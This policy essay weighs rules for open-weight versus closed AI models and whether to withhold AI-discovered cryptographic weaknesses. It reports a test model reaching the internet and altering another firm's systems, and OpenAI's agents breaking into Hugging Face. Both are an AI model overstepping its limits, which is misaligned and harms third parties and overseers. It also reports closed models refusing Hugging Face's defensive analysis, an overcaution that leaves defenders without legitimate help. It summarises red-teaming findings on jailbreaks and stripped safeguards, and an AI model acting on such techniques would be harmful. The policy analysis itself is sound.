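An open developer with the same model has worse options. It could send the weights to approved partners under contract, but a single leak would end that arrangement, and it wouldn't be an open release. Or it could keep the weights and sell restricted access to the model on its own computers. A large company could do this, though it would be a closed developer for as long as the restriction lasted. A university group might be unable to serve thousands of users.

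The other choice is to remove the capability before publishing, which may be practical for some dangers. A developer worried about pathogens could leave certain virology papers out of the training data, and most users would never notice. Cyber ability is harder to separate, because an attacker looking for a flaw in the hospital's records program uses the same skill as the programmer who has to find and fix it. Removing that skill would probably make the model worse at writing software.

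AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes this case about licensing, export control and liability rules in general. An open developer whose model exceeds a threshold may face liability for what strangers do with it, with no clear way to comply, and reasonable care is judged mainly by the practices of closed companies. This argument is still sound, but the essay's claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" is outdated, since it came eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

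However, an unequal burden isn't necessarily unfair. A rule that dangerous medicines must stay out of customers' reach changes little for a pharmacy with a counter and a good deal for a self-service shop, but few people would call the rule biased. The burden on open developers is fair to the extent that it reflects a real difference in risk, and there is such a difference, as AI Frontiers concedes. Under the essay's proposal, governments could restrict an open model only when the risk is unacceptable and they can't reduce it by less burdensome means. That is a sensible test, and officials could apply it to closed models too.

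Rules can also give open and closed developers different duties for the same purpose. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Özcan and colleagues describe, both should take core safety measures before release. Open developers can't monitor what happens afterwards, so the code puts more weight on their earlier safeguards, their documentation and the warnings they give to companies that build on the model. This avoids requiring monitoring that open developers can't do, but it doesn't settle what should happen when the safeguards aren't good enough.

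### The August exemption and what has happened since

The White House framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them, Axios reports. At a conference in Las Vegas, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it. He also warned that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

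Accounts differ on whose open models the exemption covers. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as applying to models from American companies, while The Straits Times reports that officials said Chinese models would also escape testing. The difference matters little in practice because the review is voluntary. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's good graces and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

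The government reviews models before release, when every model is still closed because its weights are on the developer's own machines. At that stage, the exemption for open models therefore depends only on what the developer plans to do. An outside testing company set up a cybersecurity test wrongly, which let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and alter another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, the day after officials presented the framework. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it makes no sense for this plan to exempt version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 would need.

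He is right about that. If testers miss a danger in a closed model, the company can still withdraw it, so testing beforehand matters most for a planned open release. The exemption could also reward a developer for announcing an open release, skipping the review and then keeping the model closed.

Officials have not promised to keep the exemption. At the meeting on 4 August, they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal report that open models may face review later if their capabilities make a breakthrough. Ending the exemption then would make sense, because the government would start testing open models when they became dangerous enough to matter. But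 officials haven't said publicly what would count as a breakthrough, and the threshold is also secret, so an open developer can't tell how long its exemption will last.

The administration seems not to have changed the exemption since. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 20 August that open-weight AI is missing from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security, but that decision is about priorities, not testing. At the end of September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

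The voluntary accord from that day may affect open developers more than the framework does. Its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which is one of the leading American developers of open-weight models. CNA reports that on 3 December the six companies agreed to announce, by the end of the year, a process for controls that stop their models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments apply to the whole company, whether it sells a model or gives it away. But they contain no capability threshold, so a company could meet all of them and still publish a model that is very good at attacking hospitals.

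Even open developers might not want to be exempt from review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles without a review. But open developers also have reason to worry that customers will favour reviewed models, and companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit one. Officials could easily fix this by letting any developer volunteer for review, without expecting developers of open models to do so.

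### Who gains from equal treatment

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn Washington about powerful open-weight models, but their positions differ. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objects that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and he has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. In the Axios article *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, OpenAI, which has published an open-weight model, said it supports open source within a national framework, but it hasn't explained how that would work. A spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open models were "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for quick American evaluations.

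Amodei's argument is strong because he starts from what a released model can do and would accept the same review for his own company. He also has an obvious interest in it. If the government decided that the best models were too dangerous to publish, Anthropic could still sell access to its own, and its customers would lose their cheapest alternative.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, and other critics say that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which an industry's established companies get rules that protect them from competitors. The rule could have this effect even if its purpose is safety, because it would make it harder for smaller rivals to release models.

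Much of that effect comes from a company's size, not from whether it publishes its weights. In a hypothetical example, a $2 million review would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for a laboratory with $20 million. A small closed start-up would suffer just as much as a small open one. Nvidia and Meta could easily afford the review, yet the exemption covers them too. If officials are worried about small companies, testing their models for free would be better than exempting them.

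Open developers have also lobbied for rules that suit them. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, which were trying to prevent possible restrictions on Chinese open models. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two of his cabinet secretaries the week before the August meeting. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it gains when more people run them. Sacks's argument is a good reason to check who gains and who loses from a rule, but it can't show whether a particular model is safe to publish, and Amodei may be correct even if he is self-interested.

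Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, thinks it is right in principle to treat open and closed developers differently. His Washington Examiner essay, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), argues that a closed developer controls a specific model, its safeguards and the computers it runs on, so a review can examine what customers will use. People who download an open model soon produce thousands of variants, so a government test of the original could be out of date in days and give users a false sense of official approval. He would rather test the systems that people actually run, including the tools, passwords and network access they give a model. He thinks open developers should publish evaluations that others can repeat, and the government should publish the categories of capability that interest it.

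Oktenli is right that testing only the original model is misleading, but the natural remedy is to test a modified version as well, since testers can remove the safeguards before release just as users will afterwards. His proposal to test working systems would help with hospitals and banks, which would cooperate, but not with a criminal running the model privately, who wouldn't submit the system for testing.

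MacCarthy answers the objection about removable safeguards differently, arguing that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by further training or distillation, and that this is a bad reason for leaving safeguards out. His comparison understates the difference, because a closed developer can refuse to offer further training or can check what customers train on. He responds better to the claim that nobody could enforce a ban on a dangerous open model, noting that American law reaches the download platforms and cloud companies most users depend on. A banned model would survive underground, but ordinary companies wouldn't use it. The ban would greatly reduce casual misuse, though perhaps not use by foreign intelligence services.

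He also cites a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone. To show that it was dangerous, someone would have to check whether the answer was correct and told the reader more than a textbook would.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* makes a more unusual proposal, which would give closed companies a reason to release model weights. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so they can work together against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, only laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk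 evaluations, would receive this protection.

The trade is attractive because it spreads the benefits of open models without requiring anyone to publish a dangerous one. It would also give the public something in return for letting a few large companies cooperate. But the institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. A model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that it threatens the companies' intellectual property. If the evaluators keep rejecting models, the schedule will lead to few releases. The trade also offers nothing to a developer that already publishes its best model and wants to keep doing so.

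### An invented example: 52 as shipped, 66 after modification

Two American companies have trained identical models. Officials measure cyber ability as the percentage of test tasks that a model passes, and they have set the threshold at 60. The model scores 52 with the safeguards it ships with. The testers then train it to stop refusing and give it practice on attack code, as users with the weights could do, and it scores 66.

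The closed company will sell access through its own service, where customers can't make these changes, while the open company will publish the weights. The best model already available for download scores 55 after the same kind of modification. These numbers and those in the rules below are made up.

Applying the same threshold and the same duty to both companies means that a model that scores 60 or more may go only to approved users. If officials test the model as shipped, both companies pass with 52, but people who download the open version can soon have a model that scores 66. If officials use 66 for both, the open company can't publish, and the closed company has to limit its model's cyber abilities to approved users, even though its customers would only have had a model that scores 52.

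Scoring each *release* by the most its users could get out of it would be more accurate. The closed release then scores 52 and the open one 66, under one rule with one threshold. Anthropic's filters on Fable failed in June, so testers would need to make a serious attempt to get around the closed company's filters. If a trick raised the closed release's score to 63, that release would fail as well. The closed company could repair its filter and try again, as Anthropic did, but the open company has no filter to repair.

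**Same limit on added risk.** Officials ask how much a release adds to what people can already get. With a limit of five points, the closed company passes, since its users get 52 and anyone can already reach 55 with a downloaded model. The open release would add 11 points and fail. This rule comes closest to treating the companies according to the harm they might do. Unlike a fixed threshold, it also adjusts as other models improve.

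But the limit would be hard to measure. On a test with 100 tasks, the 11-point difference between scores of 66 and 55 has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could easily be luck. Getting the margin down to five points would take more than 700 tasks. Using the same tasks for both models would shrink the margin somewhat, because some tasks are hard for every model. Points are also a poor unit of risk. Going from 40 to 45 may give an attacker nothing useful, while going from 62 to 67 may let the model finish an attack that it could only partly complete before.

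A series of small steps could also defeat the limit. If three developers each publish a model in turn that adds exactly five points, the public's score rises from 55 to 70 without anyone breaking the rule. Officials would also need a ceiling above which releasing a model would require a separate decision, however little it added.

**Exemption for open weights.** The open company publishes at once, with no government testing required. The closed company, with the same model, may face a review of up to 30 days if officials go by the score of 66. The open release therefore gets less scrutiny, even though it lets the public use the model at a score of 66 and the closed release only at 52. The benefits are that researchers get the model immediately and the open company has no legal costs. This trade-off is reasonable while open models are well below the threshold, but not once they have passed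 it.

**Open release after a delay.** In this version, the open company may publish its model nine months after finishing it and may sell gated access in the meantime. The closed company sells its service from the first day. The open model still scores 66 when it comes out, so the rule works only if a model with that score is less dangerous nine months later. The delay might help with software, because the makers of the hospital program can use gated models to find and fix its flaws before the release. It probably wouldn't help with pathogens, because a method for making a virus is about as dangerous nine months later.

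OpenAI already does something like this by choice. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS in part because it was behind the company's best closed models, and released the closed GPT-5 two days later. GPT-OSS was a side project for OpenAI, but under the rule, a company whose whole business is publishing the best model it can make would always release nine months late.

In the last column of the table, the only change is that a foreign developer has published a model that scores 64 after modification. The American open release would therefore add two points instead of 11.

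| Rule | Closed developer | Open developer | If a foreign model scoring 64 is already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold and duty, with each release scored by the most its users can get | Sells to everyone (52) | Can't publish (66) | Same result, but the ban keeps only two points from the public |
| Added risk of no more than five points | Sells to everyone (adds nothing) | Can't publish (adds 11) | Open developer may publish (adds two) |
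| Exemption for open weights | Sells, perhaps after a review | Publishes at once, without a government test | Same result, with much less added danger |
| Open release after nine months | Sells to everyone | Sells gated access, then publishes | Same delay, for little benefit |

All four rules give the open and closed developers different results in the original case. The limit on added risk best justifies the difference, because it restricts the open developer only while its release would make the public noticeably more dangerous. In practice, testers would have to apply this limit by judging what new things attackers could do, rather than by subtracting one score from another.

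All of these rules except the exemption need someone to test the model before release. There is some agreement on this testing. The AI Frontiers essay, which strongly favours open release, accepts that governments could require outside evaluations if necessary, with the findings shared with a body such as CAISI and a written explanation of the decision to release. MacCarthy wants the same testing but would ban a model after a bad result, while the essay would require confident evidence of serious risk first.

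### How foreign open models change the benefit

An American restriction keeps an ability from the public only if people can't download it elsewhere. In the example, the foreign model reduces the benefit of stopping the open company, from 11 points to two. The drawbacks stay about the same or grow, since users who would have chosen the American model can choose the foreign one instead.

Many users already choose Chinese models, which made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Licences are part of the attraction. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models came with one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

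*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November congressional report on why American companies use these models. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, 60% of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines, but OpenRouter's customers may be more sensitive to price than most. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility", and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

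An American rule that stopped only American open releases would push more companies towards foreign open models such as DeepSeek's, which would create security risks. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for the American comparison models. Openness alone didn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's open model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the figures may have changed.

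Closed models can fail defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help them analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, running it on their own servers. A better system of gated access might have solved the problem if Hugging Face had been approved in advance.

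Some American restrictions can still be useful after a foreign release. Two models with similar total scores may pass different tasks. If the American model's extra two points came from breaking into well-defended systems, which no public model could do before, they would matter more than the other 64. RUSI found that closed models have kept an advantage on the hardest tasks of this kind. Officials should therefore compare the models on the most dangerous tasks, including with the foreign model's safeguards removed. If the foreign model arrives some months after the American one, the restriction has at least delayed public access to similar capabilities by those months.

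The government could also try to reduce the use of foreign models directly. Last year the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, Axios reports. The Commerce Department weighed putting developers on its Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence to deal with them. By November 2026 officials had imposed no such restrictions and were discussing a milder rule making companies like Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would not stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights.

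Stronger measures would make research harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. He also thinks the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the administration doesn't want, which suggests it is hard to help American open developers without also helping Chinese ones.

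MacCarthy would require any model sold or offered in the United States to pass a safety review, whether it is open or closed, American or foreign. He thinks this would give China a reason to cooperate on controlling dangerous models. It might, because Chinese developers want American customers. But Moonshot earns nothing directly when someone downloads Kimi for free, so losing the American market would hurt it less than it would hurt a company that sells access. The requirement would work best as part of an agreement under which both governments tested models before release.

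China's proposed export controls could make American restrictions more useful again. If the final rules stop Chinese companies from publishing their largest models, the best foreign model available for download may stay near its present level while American models keep improving. A permanent exemption would then let American developers release increasingly capable models with no foreign equivalent, whereas a limit on added risk would begin to block those releases without needing to be amended.

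## Deciding whether to withhold a dangerous finding

Security researchers usually handle dangerous findings by coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can repair a weakness, giving them time to do so, and then telling everyone. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days. Coordinated disclosure would work well for the hospital flaw, because one company can write the fix and the hospitals can install it.

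A weakness in cryptography itself is much harder to handle this way. The same mathematics protects browsers, bank cards, software updates and military radios, so no single company can fix the weakness, and fixing it may take years. OpenAI and Anthropic faced such weaknesses in late 2026.

### The December 2026 findings

In a joint statement published by OpenAI, the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies say they promptly told the US government, but they haven't given the dates.

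The public first heard about this on Wednesday 2 December, from two official statements that differed sharply in tone. The NSA said in a press release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computers, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). It told operators of military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

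Both statements can be true. The NSA was mainly addressing people who must keep secrets for decades, and it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A weakness that nobody can exploit this year is serious for them but matters much less to someone paying for groceries. But according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), the agencies didn't explain this well, and they named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms. Bitcoin fell and cybersecurity shares rose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by Saturday a US official was assuring the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

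Eight large technology companies backed the call to upgrade on Wednesday evening. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something important, but added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet," according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves on Saturday 5 December. They said in a statement that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only by staff, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

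No one has publicly said or reported that the government formally classified the findings. The companies say they chose the restrictions themselves, after consulting closely with officials on what to disclose and when. Classifying the findings under Executive Order 13526 would have been difficult because they seem to belong to the companies. The agencies could classify their own analysis, and perhaps they have. Prince's silence is equally consistent with a classified briefing and a promise to the companies, and he didn't say which.

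The voluntary arrangement applies only to those who agreed to it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the companies had committed in the White House accord, which is also voluntary, to act responsibly. A laboratory in another country that finds the same weaknesses has made no such commitment.

### Two sets of findings that Anthropic published

Anthropic had made the opposite choice earlier in the year. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review and that the model found the weakness in about 60 hours, working largely on its own. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the public release with a mailing list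 run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. No production system was using HAWK, so publication put nobody at risk.

The other case was a set of four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, just before the NSA's warning, and many people confused the two cases. The papers concern lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. One paper describes an attack that is faster in theory, but it needs a large quantum computer and is far slower than known attacks at the key sizes people use. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice-based systems. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, in a report the Hindustan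 Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The companies also say the two are unrelated.

The remedy for the withheld weaknesses is to move to the post-quantum standards, but someone who confuses those weaknesses with the findings in the lattice papers may think AI has just broken the standards and decide to wait. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 outside cryptographers who assessed the lattice papers, specifically advised against delay.

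Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that Anthropic had shared the lattice results privately with several cryptographers in November. Even this short period of secrecy went badly. According to the blogger thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a scrambled version of one paper's title on 29 November. Someone had unscrambled it by 7:10 the next morning, about 11 hours before Anthropic published. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the weeks of secrecy "shameful" and blamed them for needless panic.

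Anthropic's three choices follow a sensible pattern. It published when no system in use was at risk, after giving the affected experts some warning, and withheld the method when systems in use depended on the mathematics. Glazer's criticism is fair for the lattice papers, which turned out to be harmless in the short term, but Anthropic could be confident of that only after somebody had checked them.

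### Whether outsiders should see the December findings

Cryptographers disagree about withholding the December methods. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, told the Wall Street Journal that disclosure improves security, while vagueness does not. He thinks other researchers will probably soon reproduce the results with unrestricted AI systems, and may already have done so. Nick Sullivan, who worked on cryptography at Apple and Cloudflare, accepts that others may be able to reproduce the results, but thinks temporary secrecy gives defenders time and reduces the harm. Both views appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report.

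They disagree about what defenders can do in the meantime more than about whether others will find the weaknesses. In favor of Schneier's view, a hospital that can afford to replace only a tenth of its systems next year needs to know which ones are at risk. Outside experts also can't say whether the companies have overstated the work if they can't see it. Schneier had pointed out in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that a result can astonish the field and still be far from breaking real traffic. If the December weaknesses are like that, publishing them would be safer than it sounds.

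Sullivan's argument is stronger if the attack is practical or nearly so. An attacker needs only one working method, while defenders have to change millions of systems, and nobody can withdraw a method once it is published. A few months' delay also harms outside researchers relatively little, provided somebody tells the main operators what to fix.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports withholding discoveries while people assess and repair the damage, but she opposes slowing the research itself because mathematics can't be confined to one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in demand for new cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and the joint statement cites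 her argument with approval.

OpenAI's own practice may be less consistent. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a 30 November report in *The Information* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Five days after that report, OpenAI described testing its models' cryptographic abilities as best practice. Perhaps a small team runs the tests while everyone else avoids the subject. That would be reasonable, whereas a complete halt would leave the weaknesses for someone else to find.

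OpenAI and Anthropic could also disclose more without publishing an attack, such as the name of the affected system or roughly how much computing power an attack needs. The review group wants laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Reporting failed attacks seems fairly safe, and it would help people choose replacement systems. But if a company listed nine common systems that had resisted and left out a tenth, readers would infer that the tenth was vulnerable.

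Many cryptographers suspect that the unnamed method is P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography, though neither company has confirmed it. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256. The NSA told operators to remove several methods, without saying that any of them was broken. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objects, in a post that int08h summarises, that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago, so leaving it out again is weak evidence. If the suspicion is right, hiding the name now protects very little, although hiding the attack method may still be worthwhile. If it is wrong, some operators are spending their first months on the wrong repairs.

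### Cryptographers and the NSA, 1977 to 1981

The NSA had a similar dispute with academics in the early days of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers set up a secure connection without first sharing a secret. Before the mid-1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, warning that publishing cryptography papers could break the arms export rules. He wrote as a private member, and the NSA said it hadn't asked him to write.

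Researchers took the warning seriously anyway. At MIT, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman stopped mailing copies of their paper on RSA, the encryption system named after them, until lawyers had reviewed the question. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work himself at a conference that October, because the university's lawyer thought it could defend a professor more easily than a student. The RSA paper appeared in a journal in February 1978.

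The NSA then tried invention secrecy orders on private work, including a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew them after protests. Its director, Bobby Inman, turned to negotiation. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which the researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

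Some researchers did send in papers, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. As a result, very little stayed secret, and authors and journals still decided what to publish. The outcome looks good in hindsight, because open research produced the cryptography that internet commerce depends on. But the academics were mostly publishing ways to protect information, and no bank relied on RSA in 1977. Publishing a way to break a system already in wide use is more dangerous.

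### The H5N1 papers, 2011 and 2012

Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers during the debate. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted about a year.

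The plan to remove the details was hard to carry out because health laboratories in countries with infected birds might need them to recognise a dangerous strain, and nobody had a workable system for sharing the details with those laboratories while keeping them from everyone else. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the American board reconsidered revised versions, backing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and granted one in April. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

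The details therefore stayed out of the journals for about six months after the board's first recommendation. That was enough time to review the findings more fully, but not to vaccinate the world. In cryptography, by contrast, defenders can use such a delay to replace the vulnerable algorithm.

The H5N1 case also shows that anyone who withholds a dangerous finding needs a way to get the details to the right people. OpenAI and Anthropic seem better placed to do this, since someone had briefed Cloudflare before the public knew. But nobody has said who chooses which companies get a briefing, and a small hospital supplier probably wouldn't get one.

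### Estimating how long a finding stays secret

A method stays secret until someone else discovers or steals it. To judge whether withholding it is worthwhile, a decision maker has to compare that date with the date of the repair. Nobody knows either date in the December case, but there is some evidence about each.

#### Independent rediscovery

Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, though they don't say they found the same one. The timing suggests that the necessary abilities are already spreading among the leading companies. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the three agencies also expect these AI capabilities to come into wide use, including by criminals and American adversaries.

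The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open model matching it. It gives a rough idea of when anyone with enough computers could try to use that capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months in May 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber tasks in July.

Neither figure measures cryptanalysis, the work of breaking codes. An open model that matches a closed one at hacking websites may be much worse at new mathematics. Someone also has to give the model the right problem, pay for the computing and recognise a correct answer, which adds time. But a rival closed laboratory could make the same finding before any open model does.

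*Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street, argues that capabilities spread faster than one would expect from the restrictions on a single model. It says the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got results comparable to Mythos's within weeks by running older open-weight models on the same code. The blogger xm4ch1n3 (2026) qualifies this by saying that an open model finds the same flaws if someone points it at the right target. Confirming a flaw in a known place is much easier than searching a whole program for it. R Street says Aisle's approach was to search everywhere, which would answer the objection, but it doesn't describe the tests in enough detail to show how much the models were told. Vague warnings in cryptography may help rivals in a similar way, since they reveal that there is something to find and roughly where to look.

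The history of cryptography suggests much longer delays before a secret finding is rediscovered. Clifford Cocks, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977. IBM researchers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, about 16 years later. IBM had built its own cipher to resist the attack before the attack became public. These are only two cases, from a time when people did the searching. AI probably shortens the delays, perhaps greatly, as the 60 hours spent on HAWK suggest.

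#### Theft and leaks

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, though it relied on two unnamed people, according to Daily Sabah. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a leading intelligence service takes level 4 or 5.

The scale is about protecting model weights, but a finding is easier to steal than weights because a mathematical method might fit in a few pages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that any code-breaking methods the laboratories discover may be vulnerable to theft. Briefing a company lets it start repairs sooner but adds people who could leak the finding.

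#### Repair

Replacing cryptography is slow because people first have to find where it is used. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the NSA's instructions, which include inventorying the cryptography in use and planning to replace hardware where necessary. Some devices check their own software with a key built in at the factory, and that key may be impossible to change after purchase.

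Much of this work already had deadlines, and the table compares them with the two open-weight lags. The lags are counted from 2 December because the companies haven't said when they made their discoveries. The January 2027 deadline comes from *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026), published by CipherWatch, a small specialist site. The goal for the start of 2031 comes from WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*.

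| Date | Repair deadline or lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New national security purchases must meet the NSA's post-quantum rules | CipherWatch |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting P-256 keys from the organisations that vouch for websites | int08h |
| 2 April 2027 | *Four months after the announcement* | |
| 30 June 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic finish moving their own systems | OpenAI |
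| 2 July 2027 | *Seven months after the announcement* | |
| 2029 | Google's recommended deadline for moving to post-quantum standards | Sabin |
| 2030 | US deadline for key exchange in the government's most important systems | Matishak and Martin |
| Start of 2031 | American and British goal for upgrading to quantum-resistant encryption | WPXI |
| 2031 | US deadline for digital signatures in those systems | Matishak and Martin |
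| 2035 | US agencies finish the whole transition | Matishak and Martin |

If the lags were a good guide, OpenAI and Anthropic would finish their own repairs at about the time the secret got out, and nearly everyone else would be years late. The situation may be worse than the table suggests. If a company discovered the secret at the start of September, a four-month lag would end at the start of January.

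### A worked estimate for 2027 and 2030

A simple formula shows how much depends on the speed of rediscovery. Suppose the risk of rediscovery is the same every month, and let m be the number of months by which there is an even chance that it has happened. Let q be the chance of theft in a year. The chance that the method is still secret after t months is then:

(1/2)^(t/m) × (1 − q)^(t/12)

The next table uses an invented 10% yearly chance of theft. The end of June 2027 is about seven months after the announcement, and the end of 2030 is about 49 months after.

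| Time to an even chance of rediscovery | Still secret at end of June 2027 | Still secret at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, Epoch's lag | 28% | 0.01% |
| 7 months, the longer UK figure | 47% | 0.5% |
| 4 years, as with RSA | 85% | 32% |
| 16 years, as with differential cryptanalysis | 92% | 54% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The monthly risk probably rises as models improve, and one historical case can't establish a typical delay. Even so, withholding the method until mid-2027 has a reasonable chance of working under any of these assumptions, while withholding it until 2030 works only if AI has barely changed the speed of rediscovery.

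Theft matters more the longer the secret has to last. With a 30% chance of theft each year, the secret has only a 20% chance of lasting to the end of 2030, even in the 16-year row. A company with level 3 security that wants to keep a method from foreign intelligence services for four years should worry about its own security at least as much as about rival researchers.

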